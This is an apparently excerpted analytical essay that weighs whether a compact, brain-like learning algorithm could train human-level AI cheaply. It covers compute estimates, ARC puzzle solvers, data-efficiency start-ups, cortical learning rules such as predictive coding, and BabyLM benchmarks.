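Byrnes thinks that, with the right algorithm, something like one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from random starting weights. He expects this to take 1,000 times less computation than developers used to train language models in 2022. He counts systems as human-level only if they could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

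His example of a 2022 model is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² operations. The RTX 4090, the top gaming card of early 2023, performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at best, so it would need

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over six years.

GPT-4 was unusually large for its time. Google's PaLM, also from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the card could do a thousandth of that in ten months. "One gaming card" and "1,000 times less" therefore agree to within a factor of ten, which is close enough for a guess like this. Byrnes says that someone with a single card might need many months, and that researchers would more likely use ten or so H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten of them would perform 2 × 10²² in 23 days.

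He bases these figures on the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimates that 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allows one arithmetic operation for each. Growing up takes about 20 years, or 6 × 10⁸ seconds. At the higher rate, that is 6 × 10²² operations, which would take the gaming card 20 years.

Byrnes then removes another factor of about 100, though he admits that he doesn't justify its size. He argues for some reduction because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could run it directly, without imitating neurons. A laptop, for example, multiplies two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. With that reduction, a childhood takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations and the card finishes in about ten weeks. The claim about a single card therefore depends on the unexplained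 factor, but a small laboratory could manage without it, because ten H100s could do even the larger total in ten weeks.

A commenter on the same essay objects that the card reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse, with few synapses active at any moment. On sparse work, a graphics card is limited by how fast it can read from memory. The RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes a second, so if every operation needed its own one-byte number, the card would run at a hundredth of its advertised speed.

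Byrnes answers that the brain doesn't store much. He first put an adult's useful knowledge at 10 gigabytes or less, which the card could read through 100 times a second. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's 24 gigabytes of memory can hold, but he stands by his conclusion. If each of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses needed its own byte, the contents would fill more than 4,000 such cards. The number of cards needed depends largely on how many synapses hold something the system can't do without.

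### The estimate on the other side

Knoche thinks the compute needed for training is unlikely to be within three orders of magnitude of what the best consumer graphics card provides. Most known ways of learning more from each example use more computation, such as building an internal model of the world and practising inside it, replaying old experience, or searching ahead before acting. Knoche also doubts the brain's learning rule would help much on a graphics card. The brain has to learn with slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with their neighbours, and a rule that copes well with those limits has no obvious advantage on hardware without them.

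In a year, the card performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Knoche's minimum is a thousand times that, or 3 × 10²⁴, which is slightly more than PaLM took and about a seventh of what GPT-4 took. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay on sudden takeoff put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000, which would make Knoche's minimum about $2 million. The true cost could be far higher. But the two estimates differ more in what they imply for a hobbyist than for a well-funded start-up.

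The disagreement between Knoche and Byrnes is also limited to training. Knoche accepts that a finished human-level model might run on a gaming graphics card, since developers can use a great deal of computation to make a small model good. A very capable model running on a home computer would therefore not be evidence for Byrnes's view.

### What would count as success

A result would be convincing if the network started from random weights, used no weights or outputs from a larger model, and learned in many different domains. Its makers would also have to disclose all the data and computation they used, and outsiders would have to reproduce the result.

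Without the rule about random weights, a lab could easily appear to have found an efficient learner by starting from a trained model. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 worked problems, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. Their training run used at most 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. But they started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, that earlier training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, over 100,000 times as much. The result shows that a model can learn quickly after extensive earlier training.

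The worked solutions in that experiment came from a Google model, so the experiment used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can make even a network that starts from random weights look efficient, because the large model has already been trained on trillions of words and its answers condense the useful part and spell out the reasoning. A small model also benefits from that earlier training, less visibly, when a large model selects its training documents. Ordinary web pages now contain a lot of chatbot-written text, so the cleanest test would use only older text.

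Not all synthetic data breaks this rule. Knoche describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns that simple rules had generated on a grid. The network then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this preparation. Generating the patterns took almost no compute and required no larger model, so a learner that used them could still qualify. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Knoche also describes, is harder to judge. A model writes new documents based on its own training texts, but the researchers used an outside model to find texts that resembled each other.

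The disclosed budget has to include failed designs. If a laboratory tries 10,000 designs, each using a thousandth of the final run's computation, the search uses ten times as much computation as the final run. The budget should also be in operations, not dollars, because chips get cheaper and programmers get better at using them. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat can match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, for under $100, but this falls far short of matching a current model with a thousandth of the computation.

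Breadth matters because programs that do one task well on little compute already exist. Byrnes estimates that a program of under 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human. When engineers know the task in advance, they can build much of what the learner needs into the design. A fair test would fix the design before outsiders choose the tasks, including language, images, control of a body and something the developers had never considered.

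Outside replication guards against lucky runs, test answers in the training data, and undisclosed help from another model. It needs to repeat the training, because querying the finished system can't show how it learned. A laboratory that kept its method secret would fail this condition even if its result were real.

### Two tiny puzzle solvers

Two systems from 2025 came closer to meeting these conditions than most. Both solve puzzles from ARC, a set of tests that François Chollet designed to measure how well a person or machine learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

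*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) describes a network of 27 million parameters that works at two speeds, a design inspired by the brain. A fast module takes several steps, then a slow module updates once and gives the fast module a new starting point, and the cycle repeats. The network then passes its internal state through the whole process again, up to 16 times, and learns when to stop. Trained on about 1,000 puzzles with no pretraining, it solved 40 per cent of the public test puzzles in the first edition of ARC. o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, scored 35 per cent.

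ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, tried the model on puzzles it had kept back, then removed parts to find out which ones mattered (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). The model got 32 per cent on the hidden puzzles, a respectable score for its size. The brain-like two-speed design was largely irrelevant, since an ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five points of the original score on the public puzzles. The repeated passes helped much more, and adding a single extra pass raised the score by 13 points.

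The network also didn't learn from a few examples the way a person does. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and a code that identifies the puzzle. It learned what the code means during training, from the puzzle's example pairs and up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated. To solve a new puzzle, it has to train again. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full version. Most of its skill therefore came from training on the particular puzzles in the test rather than carrying over from other puzzles.

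*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. The model uses a single two-layer network that keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. The network revises the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats the cycle. The model did better than its larger predecessor.

| System | Parameters | First ARC test, public puzzles | First ARC test, hidden puzzles | Second, harder ARC test, hidden puzzles |
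|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 40% | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 6% |

Large language models have since left these scores far behind.

A model with few parameters can still take a lot of computation to train. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the puzzle version for about three days on four H100s, which could perform up to 10²¹ operations in that time. That maximum is higher than Byrnes's lower figure for a human childhood.

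In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues (2025) got further by treating the puzzles as pictures. They placed each grid on a larger canvas, at varying sizes and positions, and built two-dimensional space into the design of an image-processing network. These changes raised its score on the first test from about 27 to 54 per cent. A combination of several networks reached 60 per cent, close to the average person's score. The learning method was still gradient descent, including some extra training on each test puzzle. The improvement came mainly from priors about pictures that the researchers had supplied.

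*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) limits the data even further. Its network has only 76,000 parameters and learns each puzzle from that puzzle alone, in about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20 per cent of the public test puzzles. Liao and Gu built in the knowledge that a puzzle usually works the same way if someone swaps the colours or rotates the grid. So a learner can start with random weights and still have priors that its designers wrote into the architecture.

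The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model both started from random weights and used nothing from a larger model. Their code is public, and ARC Prize tested both. They fail on breadth because each kind of task needed its own training run, and the Tiny Recursive Model also needed different architectures for different tasks. Its version that solved 87 per cent of very hard Sudoku puzzles solved none of the mazes, while another version solved most of them.

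This result barely counts against either account. The useful priors were short enough for a few researchers to write down, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to rebuild human priors with few resources. But the tasks used coloured grids, and the priors that help with conversation or chemistry may be far harder to state.

### The laboratories betting on data efficiency

Several new companies have much broader aims. One is Flapping Airplanes, which Asher Spector, his brother Ben and Aidan Smith founded in San Francisco in late 2025 to make AI learn more like people do. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company started with $180 million and may try to replace gradient descent. Its founders estimate that today's models need between 100,000 and a million times as much data as people do. Comparing a child's words with a model's tokens gives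 about the same range, but ignores everything the child sees. The range probably greatly overstates how much better a learning algorithm could be.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company raised another $1 billion in October 2026 and had no product yet. It has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and Asher Spector says that even 10 per cent more performance from each chip would be worth a great deal. Such a gain would make existing algorithms cheaper to run, but it would not help them learn from less data.

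Jerry Tworek, formerly a senior researcher at OpenAI, founded Core Automation to build models that need 100 times less data and keep learning from experience. The Decoder reports that the company was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. If it meets its data target, a model that would have needed 40 trillion tokens would need 400 billion, still 4,000 times the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard. This would be a major advance but would leave most of the apparent gap.

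许's *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* describes how Tworek hopes to get there. Tworek calls the transformer the bottleneck and thinks nobody has replaced it because alternatives used to be too hard to try. A researcher had to write difficult code, then persuade colleagues to provide the computing power for a larger trial. AI agents now write the code cheaply, so Core Automation can go back to designs that others abandoned.

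Flourish, led by Thomas Reardon, is working on brain-inspired AI that uses less energy, which is a different goal from using less data. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covers its funding. Stanciuc also lists Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, among the companies that put research before products.

As of December 2026, none of these companies is known to have published a system that meets the five conditions. Investors have funded them because they think the attempt is worthwhile, but they would think so under either account, since even a modest saving in data or chips could repay them. The work is also at an early stage. David Cahn of Sequoia, which invested in Flapping Airplanes, expects such research to take five to ten years and to include many bets that will probably fail (Cahn, in *Partnering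 With Flapping Airplanes*).

These companies can also get far more computing power than Byrnes predicts would be needed. At $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ operations, $1 billion buys 1.5 × 10²⁷, or 75 times what was used to train GPT-4. A breakthrough at one of them would not necessarily have used little compute.

### What success or failure would tell us

A result that met all five conditions would be very hard to explain if human efficiency depended on structure that takes a great deal of compute to recreate. Suppose such a result has a 30 per cent chance of appearing within ten years if the compact-algorithm account is true, and a 1 per cent chance if the costly-prior account is true. The likelihood ratio would be 30, which would turn odds of five to one against the compact algorithm into six to one in favour. These percentages are illustrative, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make the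 ratio small.

Such a result would leave some doubt about what had succeeded. Byrnes points out that once people understand the brain's method in outline, they can draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details. If the system contained thousands of settings copied from those papers, engineers would have obtained evolution's work with little compute, but the learner would not be compact. If a company had found a simple algorithm only after testing millions of candidates, the algorithm would be short and take little compute to run, but finding it would have taken a lot. The length of the code and the compute used in the search would distinguish these cases.

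Success on one narrow task has a likelihood ratio close to one, because under either account engineers who know that a task involves pictures can build in a few facts about pictures and save a lot of data. Success with the same code in a second, unrelated domain would be more informative, and each further domain would make it less likely that the savings came from knowledge the designers had built in.

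Failure to find a compact algorithm would be much weaker evidence than success, at least at first. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new kind of AI was probably 5 to 25 years away, so he wouldn't be surprised to see nothing before 2030. Suppose researchers would have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a compact algorithm if one exists. The chance of five years without success would then be 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If no such algorithm exists, failure is certain, so the likelihood ratio against it after five years is 1 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. The ratio rises to 1.7 after ten years and 3.6 after twenty-five. Even then, the evidence would support Gwern's very large network, or a short algorithm that is hard to find, as much as it supported costly priors.

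People have been looking for the algorithm for decades, and the less hardware it needs, the more people could have found it. Byrnes noted in early 2023 that people had already bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards, mostly for home computers. If one card is enough, a shortage of computing power can't explain why nobody has succeeded since. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can take a very long time to find. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that he thought might have an elegant proof nobody had found yet.

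Years of failure only roughly measure how many good ideas people have tried, and AI may soon increase that number greatly. Tworek talks of cutting an experiment from a month to a day. If agents could do ten years' worth of searching in one, a single year without success would count against the compact algorithm as much as ten years do now. Agents can't do this yet because, according to 许's report of Tworek's view, they carry out clear instructions very well but are still poor at open-ended exploration.

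## A simple learning rule found in the cortex

If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns, engineers might be able to copy its algorithm instead of inventing one. Several groups have proposed simple rules for how synapses change, and some have found supporting evidence in living animals. But even a confirmed rule would be weak evidence for either account unless we also knew what else the brain needs to learn from so little.

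### Deciding which connections to change

A vast number of synapses contribute to a swing at a ball. If the swing misses, some of them should get stronger and others weaker, but each synapse can respond only to what happens near it. The credit assignment problem is working out which connections to change after an error.

Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how to change each connection. Suppose an input x reaches a hidden neuron through a connection of strength w, and the hidden neuron drives an output through a connection of strength v. The output is v × w × x. If x is 1, w is 2 and v is 3, the output is 6. If the right answer is 5, the error is −1. Backpropagation changes v in proportion to the error times the hidden neuron's activity, −1 × 2. It changes w in proportion to the error times v times the input, −1 × 3 × 1. The computer needs v to work out the change in w, because v affects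 how far the output moves when w changes. In a deeper network, it has to work back through every later layer in the same way.

A synapse can't easily do the same, because adjusting its strength w would require the value of v, the strength of a different synapse further along. A brain could send errors back through a second set of connections, but Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, point out that these would have to match the forward connections in strength, neuron by neuron. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* also lists a timing problem. Backpropagation uses the network first and corrects it afterwards, so something has to store all the activity in between.

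These objections apply to an exact copy, but the brain might still do something close to it. O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that it must, because no other method has trained networks of comparable ability.

### Predictive coding, step by step

In predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and every connection learns from an error close to it. The network tries to reduce a quantity called the energy, which is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors:

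E = ½ Σ (x_l − w_(l−1) f(x_(l−1)))²

Here x_l is the activity of layer l, w_(l−1) is the strength of the connections leading into it, and f converts a neuron's activity into the signal it sends. The expression in the outer brackets is the prediction error of layer l.

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) explains the method with the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. The example network has one input neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and one output each for sound and smell. Every connection has a strength of 1, so the network predicts 1 for both outputs. The correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

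First, the network holds the input at 1 and the outputs at their correct values. Only the hidden neuron's activity, h, can still move. If neurons pass on their activity unchanged, the energy is

E = ½ [(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²].

Next, the activity settles. The missing sound pulls h down, while the sight of the river and the smell of salmon hold it up. Each step changes h by 0.1 × (2 − 3h), so h goes from 1 to 0.9, then 0.83, and eventually stops at 2/3, where the energy is lowest. The remaining errors are −1/3 at the hidden neuron, −2/3 at the sound output and +1/3 at the smell output.

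The connections change only after this. Each changes by the learning rate times the error at the receiving neuron times the signal from the sending neuron. With a learning rate of 0.2, the connection to sound changes by 0.2 × (−2/3) × (2/3), or about −0.09. The connection to smell gets about 0.04 stronger, and the connection from the input gets about 0.07 weaker.

| | Predicted sound (should be 0) | Predicted smell (should be 1) |
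|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation update | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one predictive-coding update | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation corrects the prediction of the sound faster, but it also makes the bear expect less salmon. For each unit of improvement on the sound, backpropagation loses 0.56 units of accuracy on the smell, while predictive coding loses 0.17.

The change in each connection depends only on quantities at its two ends. The settling step is less obviously local, because errors have to travel back through connections as strong as the forward ones. Song and colleagues start their networks with equal forward and backward strengths, which stay equal because both always change by the same amount.

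### Settling first and learning from fewer examples

Song and colleagues call this order of events prospective configuration. Neurons first shift towards the activity they should have after learning, and then the connections change to make that activity permanent. Song and colleagues argue that this initial shift makes learning efficient. Earlier researchers had treated it as a nuisance and designed their models to suppress it, so that the models would behave more like backpropagation.

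Both methods were tested on small pictures of clothing, each with its best learning rate. Networks that settled first learned faster than the others when updating after every example, and made fewer errors when each category had few examples. They also forgot less when alternating between two tasks.

The method also accounts for an odd result in people. Volunteers moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the other way on a red one. When the "blue" force later appeared with the red background, people also changed how they moved on blue, although they hadn't seen blue in that trial. In a small network whose activity settles before its connections change, the force reactivates the neuron for the blue context, so that neuron's connections can change. With backpropagation, the neuron stays silent and its connections don't change.

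All the learning tests are simulations, and most used tiny networks with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues avoided larger networks because those exceed 95 per cent accuracy on the clothing pictures whatever the learning rule. If the advantage shrinks as networks grow, it may not explain much about something as large as a brain. Settling also takes extra computation, usually about 60 steps for each update, though newer versions that change the connections during settling are about as fast as backpropagation. The tests show somewhat fewer errors from the same data, which is far from closing the two-thousandfold gap in words that remained even for an infinitely large language model.

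O'Reilly doubts that the cortex uses predictive coding. Predictive coding needs separate neurons and pathways for representing errors and representing the world, and he finds no significant evidence of this separation. In his theory, the same neurons represent a prediction and then, about a tenth of a second later, the outcome. A synapse gets stronger if activity rises between the two and weaker if it falls.

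O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) that tested this. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons outside the body for a fifth of a second at a time, ten times over. The connection got stronger when the rate rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through, and weaker when it fell from 50 to 25. Steady stimulation at either rate had no lasting effect. Under the traditional rule that neurons active together strengthen their connections, steady stimulation at 50 pulses a second should have had the largest effect.

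O'Reilly's simple rule approximates backpropagation. If he is right, the cortex changes its connections in much the same way as a language model does, and the difference in how much data they need must come from something else. That could still be a compact algorithm, such as a better way of choosing what to predict or a way of planning ahead. It could also be evolved structure or the brain's size. So if the cortex is confirmed to use a simple rule that engineers already use, that might count slightly against the compact-algorithm account.

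### One rule or several

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* describes a 2025 experiment by William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, who imaged individual synapses in mice during learning. Synapses in different parts of a single neuron followed different learning rules at the same time, whereas most artificial networks apply one rule everywhere.

Several learning rules could still have a short description. *The calcitron* presents a simple model neuron in which the calcium level at a synapse determines whether the synapse gets stronger or weaker. The model can reproduce many of the rules neuroscientists have proposed, so seemingly separate rules might be one mechanism with different settings.

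The fastest learning observed at synapses is in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory that lies outside the neocortex. Some neurons in its CA1 region are active only when an animal is in a particular place. In behavioural-timescale plasticity, a long electrical signal in a neuron's dendrites (the branches that receive its inputs) strengthens inputs that were active within several seconds of it. The older rules require activity to coincide within milliseconds.

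*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that previously silent neurons became place-sensitive within a single lap of a track. The change came after an average of about 23 laps, but the neurons had been active at the relevant spot in only about one of them. *Metaplasticity and continual learning* puts the number of repetitions at 1.4 when the change occurs naturally and 5.1 when researchers induce it. Neurons seem to become sensitive to smells in the same way. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that single neurons began to respond to an odour when researchers used light to trigger similar signals in them.

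This mechanism doesn't by itself explain why people learn from so little, because a computer can also store a fact after seeing it once. Using a few examples to deal with new cases is harder for a computer, and a neuron that learns to respond to one corner of one track doesn't show that ability. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* lists whether the mechanism operates outside CA1 as an open question. O'Reilly cites two 2025 studies of something similar in the cortex, but thinks it mainly lets output neurons adapt quickly to what slower learning has already built.

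The striatum, another part of the brain, learns in one go by a different mechanism. *Striatal endocannabinoids drive one-shot learning* (Piette, Hubert and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice avoid sticky tape after a single brief encounter with it, and that this learning in the striatum depends on endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like molecules.

### Teaching signals for individual neurons

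Backpropagation gives every neuron its own correction, but a burst of dopamine reaches many neurons at once and can't increase one neuron's activity while decreasing its neighbour's. Francioni, Tang and colleagues looked for individual corrections in the cortex (*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, 2025; published in *Nature*, February 2026).

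Normally, nobody knows what a particular neuron should do to improve an animal's performance. The researchers solved this problem by designing the task themselves. In each of six mice, they chose two groups of four or five neurons in the cortex and connected them to a display. A striped pattern turned towards a rewarded angle when the first group was more active than the second, so the researchers knew which way each neuron's activity should change.

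The researchers recorded signals in each neuron's outer dendrites and near its cell body. When the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendritic signals were larger than expected from cell body activity in the first group and smaller than expected in the second. When the pattern was turning away, these differences reversed. This happened in all six mice. Using light to activate cells that inhibit the outer dendrites eliminated the opposing signals and disrupted learning.

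A computer could extract only a little information from the signals. It correctly distinguished rewarded from unrewarded trials 63 per cent of the time and predicted success before the outcome 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The signals followed changes in the error, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Activating the inhibitory cells also reduced the neurons' overall activity, which might itself have disrupted learning.

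The McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* describes the mice as learning to switch on the right neurons, but in the 2025 preprint the first group of neurons kept roughly the same activity while the second group's fell. Francioni and colleagues also leave open whether the dendritic signals change synapses or only contribute to moment-to-moment processing. If the signals do guide learning, the cortex has something that backpropagation-like learning requires. That would make a powerful general learner in the cortex more plausible, but it wouldn't explain why such a learner would need less data than a machine.

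### Random connections that learn to learn

Most models of learning in the brain start with a circuit designed to carry errors back. In a paper published in *PNAS* in October 2026, Liao and colleagues asked whether such a circuit could form by itself. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026), written for MIT, describes the paper as showing that randomly connected units can reshape themselves into an effective network.

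The network has two streams of neurons. One carries information up from a picture to an answer, and the other carries the error back down. Connections run within each stream and between them in both directions, and all four sets start out random. Every connection follows nearly the same rule:

change = learning rate × feedback at the receiving neuron × signal from the sending neuron − decay × current strength.

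The connections between the streams come to match because the first part of the rule is the same in both directions. If one direction starts with strength 0.9 and the other with 0.1, learning adds the same amount to both, so the difference of 0.8 can only decay. If connections lose 1 per cent of their strength at each update, less than 1 per cent of the difference is left after 500 updates. Researchers had to build this matching into earlier models.

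There is no guarantee of a second match, between the path that carries answers up and the path that carries errors down. Liao and colleagues prove that the network approximates gradient descent if the mismatch stays small, and they usually see it shrink in successful runs. They also report a deeper network that failed to train.

On seven sets of pictures, the method was slightly more accurate than backpropagation on six and slightly less accurate on one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, its accuracy was 51.9 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for backpropagation. When only the upward connections could learn, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent. All of these networks were simple, and systems designed for images do far better on the same photographs.

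The main experiments also start with somewhat more structure than "randomly connected" suggests. Liao and colleagues supplied the two streams and the rule that neither can directly drive the other. They argue that genes would need to carry very little information to specify this, which seems fair. A follow-up study starts from a single random pool instead, but an evolutionary process adds and removes connections. The two accounts differ on how much computation a search like that needs at the scale of a brain.

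The comparison is also about accuracy after ordinary training, so it doesn't show that the network needs fewer examples. There is no particular reason to expect that it would, since the method approximates gradient descent.

### Where evolved structure could still be

*Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (2025) argues that almost any rule combining two signals at a neuron can imitate gradient descent, provided something keeps the connections stable. If so, we should expect to find a simple and capable rule in the cortex whichever account is true. For example, if the chance of finding one were 90 per cent under the compact-algorithm account and 70 per cent under the costly-prior account, the discovery would favour the compact algorithm by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3.

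Evolved priors could be in the wiring, the types of cell or the circuits that produce rewards. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity to explain structure-function* describes a detailed simulation of a piece of cortex with millions of synapses that follow a calcium-based learning rule. Which synapses changed depended not only on the two neurons each one connected, but also on which groups of cells fired together and how synapses clustered on a dendrite. A cortex with the same rule but different wiring would therefore learn different things, and perhaps at a different speed.

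The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone proposes that inborn reward functions, which score events as good or bad for the learner, account for much of the brain's ability to learn from little data. On this view, the cortex might run a fairly ordinary learning algorithm, while evolution supplied many specific rewards that direct it towards the right things at the right ages. For instance, an infant that finds faces and voices rewarding will spend its time on the input it needs to learn language.

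Good rewards can greatly reduce the experience an animal needs to learn. Suppose an animal has to make ten choices in a row, each between two options, and gets food only if all ten are right. If it guesses at random, it will need about 1,024 attempts on average. If it also gets a small inborn reward after each correct choice, it can find the whole sequence in at most 20 choices with the same learning rule. But those small rewards already contain information about the correct sequence, which in an animal came from natural selection.

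There is some evidence that a reward for general curiosity is not enough when the learner is otherwise ordinary. Dubey and colleagues' game-playing agent had a reward for curiosity, and the agents in the virtual chick chambers had one for novelty, yet people and chicks far outdid them. Marblestone has in mind many rewards that are more specific, though, and these experiments didn't include them.

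A commenter under Knoche's essay points to a system that learned games similar to Atari's from nearly as little play as people need. Its designers had built in general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. That suggests knowledge of how the world works can reduce the play needed more than curiosity does. Byrnes replied that the system didn't use deep learning, so it isn't evidence about the gap between people and deep networks.

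Byrnes accepts that inborn drives shape what people want, but doubts that rewards explain why people need less data than language models. His point about quantum mechanics applies here too, since evolution can't have supplied a reward for writing down the right equation. Curiosity or a teacher's approval might get a student to open the textbook, but a language model also has the textbook in its training data, and the student seems to learn more from each page. Rewards explain that difference less well than they explain why people encounter the right data.

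If Marblestone is right, the difficulty of matching how efficiently humans learn depends on how many rewards there are and how precisely they have to work together. Engineers could write a dozen simple rewards by hand, but finding thousands of finely balanced ones would take a long search unless neuroscientists could read them directly from the brain.

### A test that a discovered rule would have to pass

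To test whether the rule accounts for the brain's efficiency, researchers would put it in a generic network with near-random wiring and a few simple rewards. They would give the network as much experience as an animal gets and see whether it learned a broad range of things as quickly as the animal does. If it did, detailed wiring and special cell types couldn't be the reason, because the network would have neither.

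The task needs to be broad because a rule might happen to suit only one kind of problem. The chick chambers would be a good place to start, because a single network would have to recognise objects, keep track of hidden ones and navigate, all from a few days of input.

Researchers could learn more by testing the rule and the wiring separately:

| | Near-random wiring | Wiring copied from an animal |
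|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The starting point | Shows what the wiring saves |
| Rule from the cortex | Shows what the rule saves | Shows what they save together |

Suppose backpropagation with random wiring needs 1,000 hours of experience. If the cortical rule alone cuts that to 20 hours and the copied wiring alone only to 900, the rule is responsible for most of the efficiency. If the figures are reversed, the wiring is. If neither helps much alone but the two together need only 20 hours, evolution would have fitted the rule and the wiring to each other, and engineers would have to recreate both.

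None of the rules in this section is known to learn a wide range of tasks from little data, starting from near-random wiring. Liao and colleagues use near-random wiring but ordinary amounts of data. Song and colleagues show an advantage with less data, but mostly on narrow tasks and in small networks. O'Reilly reports that simulated networks with his rule learn a wide range of tasks, but that claim doesn't cover how much experience they need.

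Failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might be far smaller than the animal's brain or lack a region the cortex depends on, such as the hippocampus. Researchers would need to check whether larger networks did better before attributing the failure to the wiring.

### Findings that would favour costly priors

One such finding would be that each area of the cortex needs its own learning rule. Michalowski notes that the rules may differ between parts of the brain and may change as it matures. The number of trials needed to find them depends on whether engineers could tune the rules separately. If each of the 180 areas on the map that Byrnes discusses had a rule with ten settings, and engineers tuned one setting at a time, trying ten values for each, they would need 180 × 10 × 10 = 18,000 trials.

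If every trial meant training a complete learner at Byrnes's lower figure for a human childhood, 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the search would take about 10²⁵ operations, or half as many as training GPT-4. At his higher figure of 6 × 10²², it would take about 50 times as many as training GPT-4. If the ten settings in an area worked only in the right combination, that area alone would have ten billion combinations, too many for a blind search to be feasible. Rules that depend on one another across 180 areas would therefore be a serious problem for the compact-algorithm account, while a few rules shared across the whole cortex would not.

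Another would be fine wiring that is in place before the animal has any experience and that fast learning depends on. Liao and colleagues instead predict that the connections between the upward and downward streams start out random and organise themselves through development and learning. Neuroscientists could check this in newborn animals. If they found precise connections, they could scramble them in a simulation, keep the learning rule the same and see how much more experience the network needed.

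Precise wiring at birth wouldn't by itself be strong evidence for costly evolved priors, because waves of activity like those that may teach unhatched chicks about objects could have produced it without them. It would be strong evidence only if the wiring formed even when researchers blocked that activity, and if no simple growth rule could reproduce it.

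## Steady or sudden gains on tests of learning from limited data

Fixed-data tests limit how much data or practice a system can have, then score its performance. A better learner should score higher on them whether or not anyone knows how the cortex works. Scores should jump if somebody finds a compact algorithm like the brain's. If the brain's efficiency instead comes from many parts that are each hard to discover, scores should rise gradually as engineers work them out one by one.

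Three kinds of fixed-data test have enough history to examine.

| Test | What it caps | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller contest | Grammar, language understanding and knowledge of the world |
| Atari 100k | 100,000 steps in each of 26 video games, about two hours of play per game | Game scores relative to a person's |
| Fixed-text pretraining | Usually 100 or 200 million tokens | Loss on unseen text |

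None of them caps compute, so a system can improve its score by doing far more computation on each example.

### A hundred million words

BabyLM is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, in which entrants train a language model on about as much language as a child might hear. In a typical test, the model gets two nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), other tests cover question answering and pragmatics, the use of context to work out what a speaker means.

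The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer use the output of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT won in 2024 by dividing its training between filling in hidden words and predicting the next word.

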